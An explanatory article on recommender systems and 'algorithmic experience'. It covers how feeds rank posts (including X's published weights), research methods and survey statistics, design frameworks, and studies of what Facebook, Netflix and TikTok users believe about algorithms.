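# Algorithmic Experience: How Users Perceive Personalised and Recommender Systems

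## How does a recommender system work, and how do researchers study what its users think?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects or ranks items for a person by predicting what that person will like or engage with. Recommenders choose the films on a streaming service's home page and the "customers also bought" row in an online shop. They also order the posts in a feed, which is the continuous list of posts or videos that a social media app opens on. A recommender usually works without any request, so the company has far more freedom over what appears than it would with a search engine, whose results have to answer the words someone typed. Researchers call people's experience of such systems "algorithmic experience".

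Recommender systems are older than the web. In 1979 the computer scientist Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that asked readers a few questions, sorted them into stereotypes and suggested books to match. Amazon introduced recommendations to the general public in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. Social media companies adopted them later. Twitter, for instance, showed people the posts and reposts of the accounts they followed, and began ranking them by algorithm only in 2016.

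### The recommendation cycle

Most large recommenders run some version of the same loop. They collect data on what people do, predict how a given person will respond to each available item, rank the items, show a few, and use that person's response to improve the next prediction.

The data come in two forms. Explicit feedback is what a user tells the system on purpose, such as a star rating or a tap on "not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as clicks, purchases, watch time and how long a post stays on the screen. Implicit feedback is much more plentiful, because people produce it without trying. The Knight First Amendment Institute roughly estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

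The system builds a profile from such records, which is what it has stored or inferred about the user's interests and traits. A profile can reflect things the user never disclosed. Some Black Netflix users complained that the service was showing them film thumbnails with minor Black characters, and Netflix replied that it does not ask for race. Both could be right, since viewing history correlates with race closely enough for a system to personalise along racial lines without storing users' race.

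Scoring every item for every user would take too long, so a quick first pass narrows the catalogue to a set of candidates. X (formerly Twitter) has published code for its "For You" feed, along with a description of how the feed selects candidates (X, 2026). One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the network, representing the user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

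Prediction comes next, and two older ideas lie behind most of the methods in use.

*Content-based filtering* describes each item by its attributes (a song's instruments, a film's genre, the words in a post) and recommends items similar to those the user already liked. It can recommend an item that nobody has clicked on yet, but its recommendations tend to lack variety.

*Collaborative filtering* compares people's behaviour and needs no description of the items. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) implements a simple version. The program finds users whose past likes resemble the target user's, collects the items they liked that the target has not seen, and ranks those items by how many of these users liked them. Collaborative filtering can find connections that item attributes would not reveal. It works badly for new users and new items because they have no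 history to compare, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

Large services usually combine the two, and they now use machine learning to do it. X's ranking model, adapted from the Grok language model, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It takes in a user's recent history and one candidate post, and estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting the post, or following or muting its author. In other systems, a language model makes the recommendations directly, in conversation with the user.

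### From predictions to an order

A list of probabilities is not yet a ranking. To get one, the system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that sets how much that action counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Suppose a platform predicts only likes and comments, and gives a comment ten times the weight of a like.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
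| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.15 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.17 |

Post A goes on top, although the user is more likely to like post B. If the company cut the weight of a comment from ten to five, A would score 0.15 and B 0.16, and the order would flip even though the user's tastes had not changed. The user sees only the order, not the probabilities, the weights, the narrow margin between the two posts or the candidates that scored lower.

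The tenfold ratio is realistic. X added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security news site. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, puts the weight of a like at 0.5 and that of a reply at 5. These weights multiply the predicted chance that one particular viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. A report had a weight of −234, but this does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as a circulating claim had it. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score.

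The weights come partly from judgement. Some actions are better evidence than others that a person valued an item, and some are harder to predict. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) estimates these two quantities separately, using data on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, and argues that a good weight should take account of both. Companies also revise their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after an earlier release of the code. X's weights have changed since August. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December a like counted for 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown in several steps from 43.2 to 55.72. A user who correctly worked out in August how the feed behaved might therefore have been wrong about it by winter.

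Recommender systems usually adjust the weighted sum before choosing which posts to show. Ranking by the sum alone would fill the feed with the few accounts a person engages with most, so X lowers the score of each further post by the same author. According to the interpretation in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, while posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. The system narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 35.

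The system then records how the user responds, though most recommended posts get no response. The Knight First Amendment Institute put the share of recommended posts that a user engages with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The responses are also hard to interpret. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the ninth, and the system has to correct for that. It also has no data on how the user would have responded to items it never showed. Many recommenders therefore include some items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, to collect data on them, even though a few will be poor recommendations.

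A recommender system learns from engagement, meaning users' recorded behaviour, which can differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for them. To find out what users think, researchers have to ask them or design a study that reveals their views.

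### Ways of studying users

An invented example helps show what each method can do. A film service starts showing a short reason under every recommendation, such as "Because you watched two heist films", and researchers want to know whether this makes subscribers trust the recommendations more.

In an *interview* study, a researcher might ask twenty subscribers to talk through their home page. Interviews are good for finding things the researcher hadn't thought to ask about. For example, several subscribers might believe that the service is paid to promote certain films and shows a false reason for recommending them. But twenty people are too few to show how common that belief is.

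In a *survey*, researchers ask hundreds or thousands of people a fixed set of questions, so they can estimate how common a belief is and which attitudes go together. The answers are self-reports, and people can be wrong about their own behaviour, let alone the software's.

In a *controlled experiment*, the researcher decides which version of a system each participant sees. For example, half the participants, chosen at random, see reasons for the recommendations, and the other half don't. Because the groups were assigned at random, the reasons caused any difference in trust larger than chance would produce. The usual weakness is that the setting is artificial, since participants may spend only fifteen minutes with a mock-up and never watch a film it recommended.

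In a *field trial*, researchers run the comparison on the live service, with subscribers who are choosing what to watch. This captures real behaviour over weeks or months, but often gives little information about what users thought. It also generally needs the company's cooperation, and companies publish little of this work. In a 2023 essay on recommendation algorithms, the Knight First Amendment Institute identified only two published studies in which major platform companies examined the effects of their own algorithms.

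An *audit* tests the system from outside. Researchers might open new accounts, have half of them watch only heist films, and record what the system recommends to each account. They might instead ask real subscribers to donate their viewing data. An audit could show that the printed reason is false, for example because the system recommends the same film to accounts that have never watched a heist film, but it doesn't measure whether subscribers believe the reason.

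Audits are still needed despite published code. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said that the version of its code X released in early 2026 did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how the platform works. The weights released in August addressed part of that complaint. But outsiders still cannot tell from a formula that multiplies predicted probabilities what those probabilities are for a given person, because they depend on the trained model and that person's history.

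### How to read a survey result

Much of the research on trust and perceived fairness relies on questionnaires. The film service can illustrate the statistical terms researchers use to report the results.

Trust is a construct, a quality that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from people's answers to several questions. The film researchers might ask 400 subscribers how much they agree with three statements: "I can rely on these recommendations", "The service recommends films that are good for me", and "The service is honest about why it recommends a film". Subscribers rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These agree-disagree questions are called *Likert items*, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. A person's trust score is the sum or average of their answers.

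Adding up the answers makes sense only if the items move together. *Cronbach's alpha* measures whether they do. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

where variance is a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Say each of the three items has a variance of 1. If the answers were unrelated, the total score would have a variance of 3, and alpha would be 0. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the totals spread further apart. With a variance of 6.6, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6.6), or about 0.82. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7. A high alpha shows that the items agree with one another, which is less than showing that they measure trust. Three rewordings of "I like this service" would score very well.

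Suppose the questionnaire also asks how often subscribers notice the printed reasons and measures perceived transparency, which is how well they feel they understand why they get particular films. The researchers draw a model with arrows from noticing reasons to perceived transparency and from perceived transparency to trust. Software then estimates the strength of each arrow, called the *path coefficient* and written β. This coefficient is usually standardised, so a β of 0.40 between perceived transparency and trust means that subscribers who score one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on transparency score, on average, 0.40 standard deviations higher on trust, with the other variables in the model held constant.

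*Mediation* is the claim that one thing affects another through a third. If the path from noticing reasons to perceived transparency is 0.50, and the path from perceived transparency to trust is 0.40, the indirect path from noticing reasons to trust is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. If the total association between noticing reasons and trust is 0.25, the direct path is the remaining 0.05. The researchers would then report that perceived transparency mediates most of the relationship.

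The arrows in such a model are the researchers' assumption. When everyone answers only once, the data show only which answers are correlated. Subscribers may trust the service because they feel they understand it. They may equally have trusted it from the start and accepted its stated reasons without question, and so come to feel that they understand it. With those two constructs alone, the standardised coefficient is the same whichever way the arrow points, so researchers cannot use it to determine the direction. It is also possible that neither affects the other. A subscriber could score high on both because their recommendations are excellent, or because they tend to tick "agree".

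Surveying the same people again some months later helps to establish which change came first, though an outside cause could still drive both. Random assignment gives stronger evidence, because if chance decides who sees the printed reasons, a rise in trust among those users is an effect of the reasons. But the experiment randomises only the reasons, not users' feeling of understanding, so the link between perceived transparency and trust is still a correlation. The reasons might have raised trust some other way, perhaps just by making the page look more carefully made.

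## What is an algorithmic experience?

Researchers use the term algorithmic experience (AX) for how people experience systems whose behaviour depends heavily on algorithms. It includes trust and perceived transparency, the two constructs in the film-service survey. The term has two main uses: design researchers use it for a framework listing what an interface should let people see and change, and survey researchers use it for a set of attitudes that they score and relate to one another. Scholars in media studies and philosophy have written about the same encounters in other terms, and their work helps with the harder question of whether AX differs from ordinary user experience.

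### A framework for designers

*Towards Algorithmic Experience* (Alvarado and Waern, 2018) proposed AX as a way of "making the interaction with and experience of algorithms explicit". Alvarado and Waern held workshops in which users scrutinised Facebook's feed, and used the results to identify five areas that matter in social media design. The features in the right-hand column are examples.

| Area | What it gives the user | A feature that would provide it |
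| --- | --- | --- |
| Profiling transparency | A view of what the system tracks in order to personalise | A page listing the interests in the user's profile |
| Profiling management | A way to correct or adjust the profile | A button that removes "parenting" from that list |
| Algorithmic awareness | An understanding of how the algorithm works and measures behaviour | A note beside the "like" button stating what a like changes |
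| User control | A say in when and how the algorithm produces results | A switch that puts posts in order of time |
| Selective remembering | A way to stop old activity from affecting new results | An option to delete one video from the history behind the recommendations |

Profiling management and selective remembering are similar and differ mostly in scale. A user manages the profile by changing a whole category, such as westerns, and uses selective remembering to remove a single film.

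A service can do well in one area and badly in another. For example, it might let users see an inaccurate profile of themselves but not correct it. Switching to time order gives users control but reveals nothing about the profile, which is unchanged when they switch back. Some platforms have begun to show people why they are seeing certain posts, and *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (2025) gives Instagram and LinkedIn as examples. Explaining one post still reveals much less than showing the whole profile would.

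### What Netflix users said

Facebook's feed is mostly other people's posts, so it was unclear whether the five areas would suit a service that recommends films. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) mentions a later version of the framework made for film recommenders. It came from a three-part study of Netflix carried out in Belgium.

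The study began with one researcher inspecting Netflix's desktop site over two days in June 2018, noting what each element communicated to a viewer. The site seemed designed to get people watching quickly, guided mostly by recommendations. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons gave viewers their only real control over the recommender. Rows had titles such as "Because you liked" a given show, but nothing explained what data Netflix collected or which parts of the page the algorithm influenced. The researchers then ran five workshops with 15 Netflix users and later interviewed ten of them individually.

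Netflix displayed a green percentage beside each title, its estimate of how well the title matched the viewer. The percentage was presumably meant to make recommendations more convincing. Four people in the workshops and a fifth in an interview said they had never noticed it. Of those who had, one didn't understand what it meant and another wanted to know how Netflix justified it. It made the recommendations less convincing to a third, who distrusted the recommender partly because most of its recommendations had high scores, whatever their quality.

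The thumbs caused a different sort of confusion. "You really don't know what 'thumbs up' means", said one user, who also couldn't tell whether adding a film to a personal list changed anything. Two users didn't know when they were supposed to use the buttons, and four didn't use them. One possible reason, found in the inspection, is that titles a person had rated later appeared in a row called "Watch It Again", as if they had watched them on Netflix, when they might have seen them in a cinema. More generally, users can't learn what a thumbs-up does just by pressing the button, because its effect comes later, if at all, and is mixed up with the effects of everything else they have done.

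Five participants said sharing an account had "messed up" their recommendations. Netflix already offered separate profiles within one subscription, but people still shared a profile. Six wanted to erase things from the viewing history, and others wanted to pause the algorithm for a while so that certain shows would not affect their recommendations.

Netflix's promotion of its own productions drew some of the sharpest comments. Four users thought the service seemed dishonest because it kept pushing those titles, and two noticed that Netflix Originals tended to have high match scores. They objected more to the company's motives than to the quality of its predictions. Company policy was also one of the four groups of beliefs that Alvarado and colleagues identified in interviews with 18 middle-aged YouTube viewers. The Netflix users could have been wrong about the scores, because a company that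 commissions shows to suit its subscribers might honestly predict that they will like them. Nobody in the study had the data to check.

The researchers added two areas to the framework. *Algorithmic usefulness* covers how good the recommendations are, including whether the system sometimes takes a risk on less popular titles. It also depends on the catalogue. One participant felt that recommendations worked better in the United States, where Netflix offered more to watch, so a limited catalogue may be the reason for a poor experience of the recommender. *Algorithmic social practices* covers what people do together, such as sharing accounts, taking tips from friends and checking scores on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews. A "mixed accounts" mode for two people watching together would fall into this area.

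The 15 participants were between 18 and 35, tech-savvy and mostly male, and all were studying at master's level or above. If people like this overlook the match score, many other viewers probably do too. Their wish for dashboards and off switches is harder to generalise because it may come from their interest in technology. The sample is also too small to show reliably how common any view is.

The method is also partly circular. Each workshop opened with a tutorial on algorithms and AX, the discussion questions came from the original five areas, and the researchers sorted the answers under those same five headings, so the five areas were very likely to reappear. Social practices has better support, because it came from remarks that fitted none of the five. Support for usefulness is in between, because the interviewers asked about it directly. The researchers did not build and test the features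 that people requested, so the framework remains a list of plausible improvements.

### A model of attitudes

Shin, Zhong and Biocca (2020), in *Beyond user experience*, approached AX as something to measure. Their Algorithm Acceptance Model has a name that recalls the Technology Acceptance Model of the 1980s, in which people take up a piece of software if they find it useful and easy to use. The newer model adds judgements that matter more when software makes selections on someone's behalf. Its main constructs are perceived fairness, perceived transparency, the conventional components of user experience, trust, satisfaction and acceptance, which is roughly a person's willingness to use the service. In simplified form, the proposed links are:

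perceived fairness and transparency → trust → satisfaction and acceptance

The first arrow is based on the idea that people use fairness and transparency as mental shortcuts. Readers cannot check whether a news app has picked the best ten stories out of thousands, so they may judge it by how open it seems about how it picks them. *How do users interact with algorithm recommender systems?* describes such a shortcut in news recommendation: users who felt that a system was transparent and accurate also considered it convenient and useful. Shin and Park, in *Role of fairness, accountability, and transparency in algorithmic affordance*, similarly linked fairness, accountability and transparency to trust.

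Shin and colleagues concluded that AX is closely related to how users understand fairness and transparency, and that their results supported the model. The literature review *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications* summarises the main result as a positive relationship between users' algorithmic experience and their acceptance of the service.

One Netflix interviewee illustrates why a relationship of this kind is hard to interpret. He called the recommendations "an honest guess", sometimes better than those of his friends, and found the system self-explanatory thanks to labels such as "because you watched this". In a survey he would score high on transparency, trust and satisfaction, but, as with the film-service survey, researchers could not tell from his answers which came first.

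The constructs also overlap. If a good AX partly means feeling that a service is fair and open, and trust partly means believing that the service is honest, then some of the correlation between AX and trust comes from how they are defined. A high score for perceived transparency does not show that a company has disclosed anything, because a user who is confident but wrong about how a feed works can give the same answers as one who understands it.

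Experiments can provide better evidence of cause. Nguyen's master's thesis, *Delegation Uncertainty in Algorithmic Experience* (2024), treats AX as delegation, in which a person hands a task to an algorithm without knowing quite what it will do. Nguyen designed eight mock-ups of an online news service, one for each combination of including or omitting information about the algorithm's intentions, its technical workings and how the user can coordinate with it. Each participant saw one mock-up. Across 242 responses, each kind of information reduced the matching kind of uncertainty, and information about coordination also reduced technical uncertainty. People who were less uncertain about intentions and coordination trusted the system more.

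Nguyen varied only the information, so the link between uncertainty and trust is still a correlation. But the experiment is more useful to a designer than a survey that measures attitudes alone, because it connects attitudes to information that a company could put on a page.

The complaint about Netflix's own titles shows how the two uses of AX differ. A designer working from the framework would treat it as a failure of awareness and label the promoted titles, so that viewers could tell them from titles chosen to match their taste. A researcher working from the acceptance model would treat it as low perceived fairness and estimate how much lower acceptance is among people who feel that way. The framework includes no way to measure whether the labels worked. The acceptance model does measure perceived fairness, but a low score could also result from the match percentages, the order of the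 rows or something a subscriber read in a newspaper.

### How people come to notice an algorithm

Both approaches start with users who already have views about an algorithm. Bucher (2017), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, studied the situations that give rise to such views. Bucher searched Twitter for nine months from October 2014 for personal remarks about Facebook's algorithm, using terms such as "algorithm AND creepy" and "algorithm AND great". Bucher contacted 47 people, and 25 agreed to answer a few questions by email about what had prompted their tweets.

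Most participants began to notice the algorithm when it did something they didn't expect. Kayla, a 23-year-old student (all the names are pseudonyms), had posted about being single and short of money, and had recently looked at nursery decorations for a friend's baby shower. Facebook then suggested dating apps and pregnancy apps side by side. She tweeted that Facebook seemed to think she was "pregnant, single, broke and should lose weight". Shannon, a career counsellor in her forties, usually saw advertisements for wrinkle cream, and found them slightly offensive because of what they implied about her. Lucas was annoyed that the same five or six stories stayed at the top of his feed for hours.

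Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" refers to how people think about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work, and to what these ideas lead people to do. The term does not imply that the ideas are false. Several participants said they had no idea how the algorithm worked, then described in detail how they dealt with it. Kate, who ran a Facebook page for parents in her neighbourhood, posted several pictures instead of one and chose her words and timing for "maximum reach". Lucas deliberately liked and commented on posts that his friends cared about so that more people would see them. Jessa, a journalist, liked contradictory things to confuse the system.

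Bucher also argues that people's ideas about the algorithm help to shape it, because those ideas change the behaviour it learns from. This is true in a limited sense for a system like the one described in the previous section. Jessa's contradictory likes would go into her profile and, along with everyone else's behaviour, into the model's training data, but they would not change the weights that engineers set. Bucher collected people's accounts and did not record their feeds, so the study can't establish whether any of these tactics worked.

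The sample is also skewed. Everyone in it had tweeted about Facebook's algorithm, so they all knew it existed, and people are more likely to tweet about an irritation than about a feed that works as they expect. The study is good evidence of what noticing an algorithm can be like, but it can't be used to estimate how often people notice one.

The philosopher Anthony Longo argues that people do experience the algorithm, but gradually, through a long series of interactions. Longo (2025), in *How Do Social Media Algorithms Appear?*, therefore objects to the common metaphor of the algorithm as a "black box" that users never encounter. The argument draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes how things appear in experience, and in particular on Edmund Husserl's "genetic" version, which describes how an experience builds up over time. Users first have a vague, unreflective feeling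 that the feed is odd or uncannily apt. This may later develop into a folk theory, a user's own informal explanation of how the algorithm works. The process is tied throughout to how users see themselves, as it was for Kayla and Shannon.

This explains why the same feed can be a different experience in a user's first week and third year, which a questionnaire given once would miss. But the argument is based on reinterpreting encounters that other researchers had documented, and such material can't show that people generally go through the stages in that order. At least one of Bucher's participants seems to have had a theory of the algorithm before she had feelings about it. Rachel, a journalist, learned of Facebook's algorithm from an article in the *Washington Post* and then watched her feed for signs of it. She became angry only after that, because she felt it was making decisions on her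 behalf.

### Is it different from user experience?

User experience, in the ordinary sense, is everything a person perceives and feels when using a product. By that definition, algorithmic experience (AX) is part of user experience, and some AX researchers agree. Alvarado and colleagues quote an early proposal for AX as a "new stream of research on user experience". Before the term AX was common, Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues used field trials and controlled experiments to explain how the user experience of recommenders comes about.

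The best case for a separate name is that recommenders break some assumptions of ordinary usability work. A designer can test a booking form by giving ten people the same form and watching where they get stuck, but ten people who open a feed see ten different pages, which will be different again tomorrow. The form's designer also need not worry about what it implies about the person filling it in, whereas the designer of a feed that offers someone wrinkle cream does. These differences change what a researcher has to look at, but they don't make users' frustration or pleasure a new type of feeling.

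Two awkward cases test whether the distinction is worth keeping.

In the first, a woman doesn't know that an algorithm ranks her feed. She stops seeing a close friend's posts and concludes that the friend has been avoiding her. Bucher cites a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues, in which some participants made similar mistakes, attributing missing posts to the habits or intentions of friends and family. The woman is having an algorithmic experience, and an unpleasant one, if AX means experience of a system that algorithms heavily influence, but not if it means experience of the algorithm *as* an algorithm.

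An ordinary user-experience study could easily miss her problem, because she blames her friend and may well say she is satisfied with the feed. The acceptance model would do no better, since its questions about the algorithm's fairness and transparency only make sense if she knows there is one. She might tick the middle box each time, giving the researcher a score for an attitude she doesn't hold. The design framework handles the case best, because awareness is one of its five areas and a note that the feed leaves some posts out would be an obvious remedy. Under Longo's account, her unease could count as the beginning of awareness, but only once she has learned about the ranking and reinterpreted what happened.

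The second case is the reverse. Jessa, the journalist who gave contradictory likes, had moved to New York and was sleeping on a leaking air mattress. When an advertisement for air mattresses appeared in her Facebook feed, she tweeted to ask how on earth the algorithm knew. Her boyfriend had been looking at mattresses on Amazon, so tracking could explain the advertisement, though Bucher allows that it could also have been chance. If it was chance, Jessa had a vivid experience of being watched by an algorithm that had not inferred anything about her on this occasion.

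For Bucher, it doesn't much matter why the advertisement appeared, because Jessa's feeling and its effects were real. That is reasonable for understanding how people live with these systems, but less satisfactory for deciding what to change, because Jessa's story would sound the same whether or not Facebook had used her boyfriend's browsing history. Only a record of why the advertisement appeared could settle the question. If Facebook had used the browsing history, it might need to stop. If it had shown the same advertisement to much of New York, it would have nothing to stop and could at most tell her why she saw it.

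The unaware woman is affected by an algorithm she has no beliefs about, while Jessa may believe an algorithm did something it did not do. A general study of user experience could record the woman's hurt and Jessa's astonishment without asking what either thought had caused it. This seems the best reason to keep AX as a separate topic within user experience, because researchers studying it must ask what users believe the system did and compare that with what it actually did. Learning what the system did will not always reassure the user. If Facebook had told Jessa that she saw the advertisement because of her age and city, she might have accepted the explanation, or she might have doubted it, as some Netflix viewers doubted their match scores.

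## What do users know and believe about the algorithm?

Many people once used Facebook every day without knowing that an algorithm filtered their feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each participant whether a public post by a hypothetical friend, Sarah, would appear in the participant's own feed. From this and similar questions, they concluded that 25 of the 40 (62.5%) believed the feed contained everything their friends posted. If these participants missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled past it or not logged in often enough.

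The sessions ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space, a website about social research, so the figure is old. It is also not an estimate for all Facebook users, because the researchers recruited in one area and without random sampling, although they matched the national mix of age, gender, race and income.

### Seeing what the feed left out

Eslami and colleagues built FeedVis, a program that collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends. It showed every post in a left column and only the posts from the participant's feed in a right column. Fifteen of the 25 unaware users were very surprised at how much longer the left column was. Eleven discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had thought these friends never posted, and one participant said of a friend, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person".

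Nineteen participants, some of whom already knew about the filtering, were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts. But by the end of the study 21 appreciated the filter, often because they had read what it removed, such as birthday wishes and comments between other people. When participants could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden", but they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility. They disagreed more with how Facebook ranked their friends than with which posts it chose.

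Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 answered a follow-up email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. Even if all ten who didn't reply had become less satisfied, the 24 would still be a majority. The result is weaker evidence that learning about the algorithm made anyone more satisfied, because the 24 include people whose satisfaction didn't change and the study had no control group.

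### Awareness since then

Later studies suggest much higher awareness, though none repeats the 2013 test. For *Decoding algorithms*, Lomborg and Kapsch (2019) interviewed 16 people in Denmark. Only two, both over 65, seemed unaware that algorithms shaped what services such as Netflix and Facebook offered them. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 American adults in May 2025 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Ninety-two thought that their interactions with posts, videos or songs affected their own future recommendations.

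That 92% is not comparable with the 37.5% who knew about Facebook's filter in 2013. People who take online surveys for money probably know more than average about how websites work. They were also asked an easier question, which mentioned the effect and asked whether it was real, whereas the question about Sarah gave no hint. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) reviewed 169 works in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* and report that researchers generally think awareness has risen, partly through news coverage, but that the field lacks studies that follow people over time.

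Fewer people in the Prolific survey knew about the collaborative side of recommendation. Only 57 thought their interactions affected what other people saw, and 28 were unsure.

### How people form theories

Once people know that a system is choosing what they see, they start to explain it. Researchers disagree about how developed an explanation must be to count as a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock et al., 2018) lists four definitions in use. One requires a theory about causes, while another accepts any informal idea about a system's consequences, such as "Algorithms ruin everything".

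Users often start thinking about algorithms when something surprises them. Swart (2021), in *Experiencing Algorithms*, interviewed 22 people aged 16 to 26 and found that they began to make sense of algorithms when a feed violated their expectations or made its personalisation explicit. Most participants in Bucher's study of the "algorithmic imaginary" noticed Facebook's algorithm in a similar way.

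People can also draw conclusions about an algorithm from its ordinary output. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, and 89% of them drew on cues from the platform itself. An exchange student from Singapore concluded that Instagram ignored location, because posts by friends in the United States did not rank above posts by friends back home. Another participant saw a button for hiding similar content and inferred that a post's content affects its ranking.

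Half of the 28 people combined such cues with outside information, mostly from friends, partners and the media. One woman already suspected that likes and comments mattered, and became sure when her boyfriend told her he had read the same thing in a Reddit post.

The participants who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills for the group, and those who relied only on other sources all had below-average skills. These subgroups are small, but they suggest that advice matters most to people who find the software hard to understand. The researchers tested how firmly people held their theories by asking them to arrange cards showing what they thought influenced the feed, then offering cards with factors they hadn't mentioned. The researchers judged 17 theories to be flexible and eight rigid, and could not classify the other three. People with rigid theories tended to rely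 on their own observations, so they had little contact with anyone who might have corrected them.

A change to a platform can prompt many users to theorise about its algorithm at once. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything*, classified 102,827 of these tweets, most of them by machine. About 22% expressed a theory about the new algorithm, which the users had not yet seen. Roughly three-quarters of those theories were abstract, treating the algorithm as an outside force, as the opposite of chronological order or as a copy of Facebook. The rest held that the algorithm would favour popular posts, posts that suited Twitter, or posts it rated as relevant to the user.

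### The main theories

People have more specific theories about a feed they use. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) identified ten such theories among 40 Facebook users. The list below follows Quartz's account in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*.

| Theory | What the user believes |
| --- | --- |
| Personal engagement | The more I interact with someone, the more of their posts I see |
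| Global popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people |
| Format | Some types of post, such as plain text, reach more people than others |
| Narcissus | I see more from people who are like me or in my groups |
| Original content | My own photo travels further than one I share from another page |
| Control panel | My settings and the things I hide determine what appears |
| Loud and quiet friends | Facebook limits people who post constantly |
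| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything about me and is unknowable |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra space |
| Randomness | Facebook shows a random share of each friend's posts |

Several of these theories would fairly describe some real recommender. For instance, X's published code lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, much as the loud-friends theory would predict, but that doesn't show that Facebook did so in 2013.

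A theory can also be useful without being accurate. Quartz recounts Willett Kempton's 1986 study of how people understand heating thermostats. Some people wrongly think a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it up further gives more heat, yet in some cases they use less energy than people with a more accurate theory.

Many of TikTok users' theories about the algorithm concern unfairness. According to the studies that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, some users believe that it suppresses content connected with marginalised groups, including those defined by race, body size, disability, social class or LGBTQ+ identity.

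The mathematical model in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* shows how what looks like suppression could happen unintentionally. Suppose that most readers on a book site like bestsellers and a few like poetry. The recommender has seen only part of what each person likes, so it fills in the gaps from the strongest patterns in its data. Because there are so few poetry readers, their pattern is weak, and the recommender discards it and offers them bestsellers. A poet who noticed that the system was burying poetry might wrongly suspect a policy against it.

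### Acting on a theory

The user whose remark gave the 2016 study its title liked posts and then hid them, to show approval without being shown more like them. Other people in the 2015 study visited a friend's page so that the friend would "pop up on News Feed again", or deliberately ignored people they wanted to see less of. A few liked or commented on their own posts to spread them further. After seeing FeedVis, 21 of the 30 people who answered the follow-up said they had begun trying to influence what they saw.

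Fedorova and colleagues asked their 100 respondents about such tactics directly. They defined an interaction broadly, to include watching or listening as well as liking and commenting.

| Purpose | Had interacted on purpose | Had avoided interacting on purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To change their own recommendations | 68 | 62 |
| To change other people's recommendations | 20 | 20 |

Thirty-two people had interacted with content, held back from interacting, or both, to influence other people's feeds (bottom row). Most of those who interacted wanted to promote a creator or cause they supported. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a TikTok video by a woman raising money, so that more people would see it. Those who held back often wanted to stop something spreading, such as a sensational news story.

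TikTok users have organised campaigns to boost authors and creators they believe the algorithm suppresses. In the model, such a campaign can work if enough bestseller readers also engage with one poetry book. The pattern then becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep, and it recommends the book to the people who wanted it. But if the bestseller readers engage with poetry too much, the system will mistake them for poetry readers. Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using data from the book site Goodreads. It improved recommendations for the readers it was meant to help and hardly affected overall accuracy. However, they assumed that 80% of the users mainly interested in the most popular books would take part, and few real campaigns could recruit on that scale.

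People who have a theory about the algorithm do not always know how to act on it. The belief that Facebook is unknowable, for example, gives them little to try. When participants in the 2016 study were asked how they would change their feeds, they used only the personal engagement and control panel theories, and eight of the 40 could not think of any way to do it. Swart likewise found that knowing about algorithms did not necessarily lead young people to intervene.

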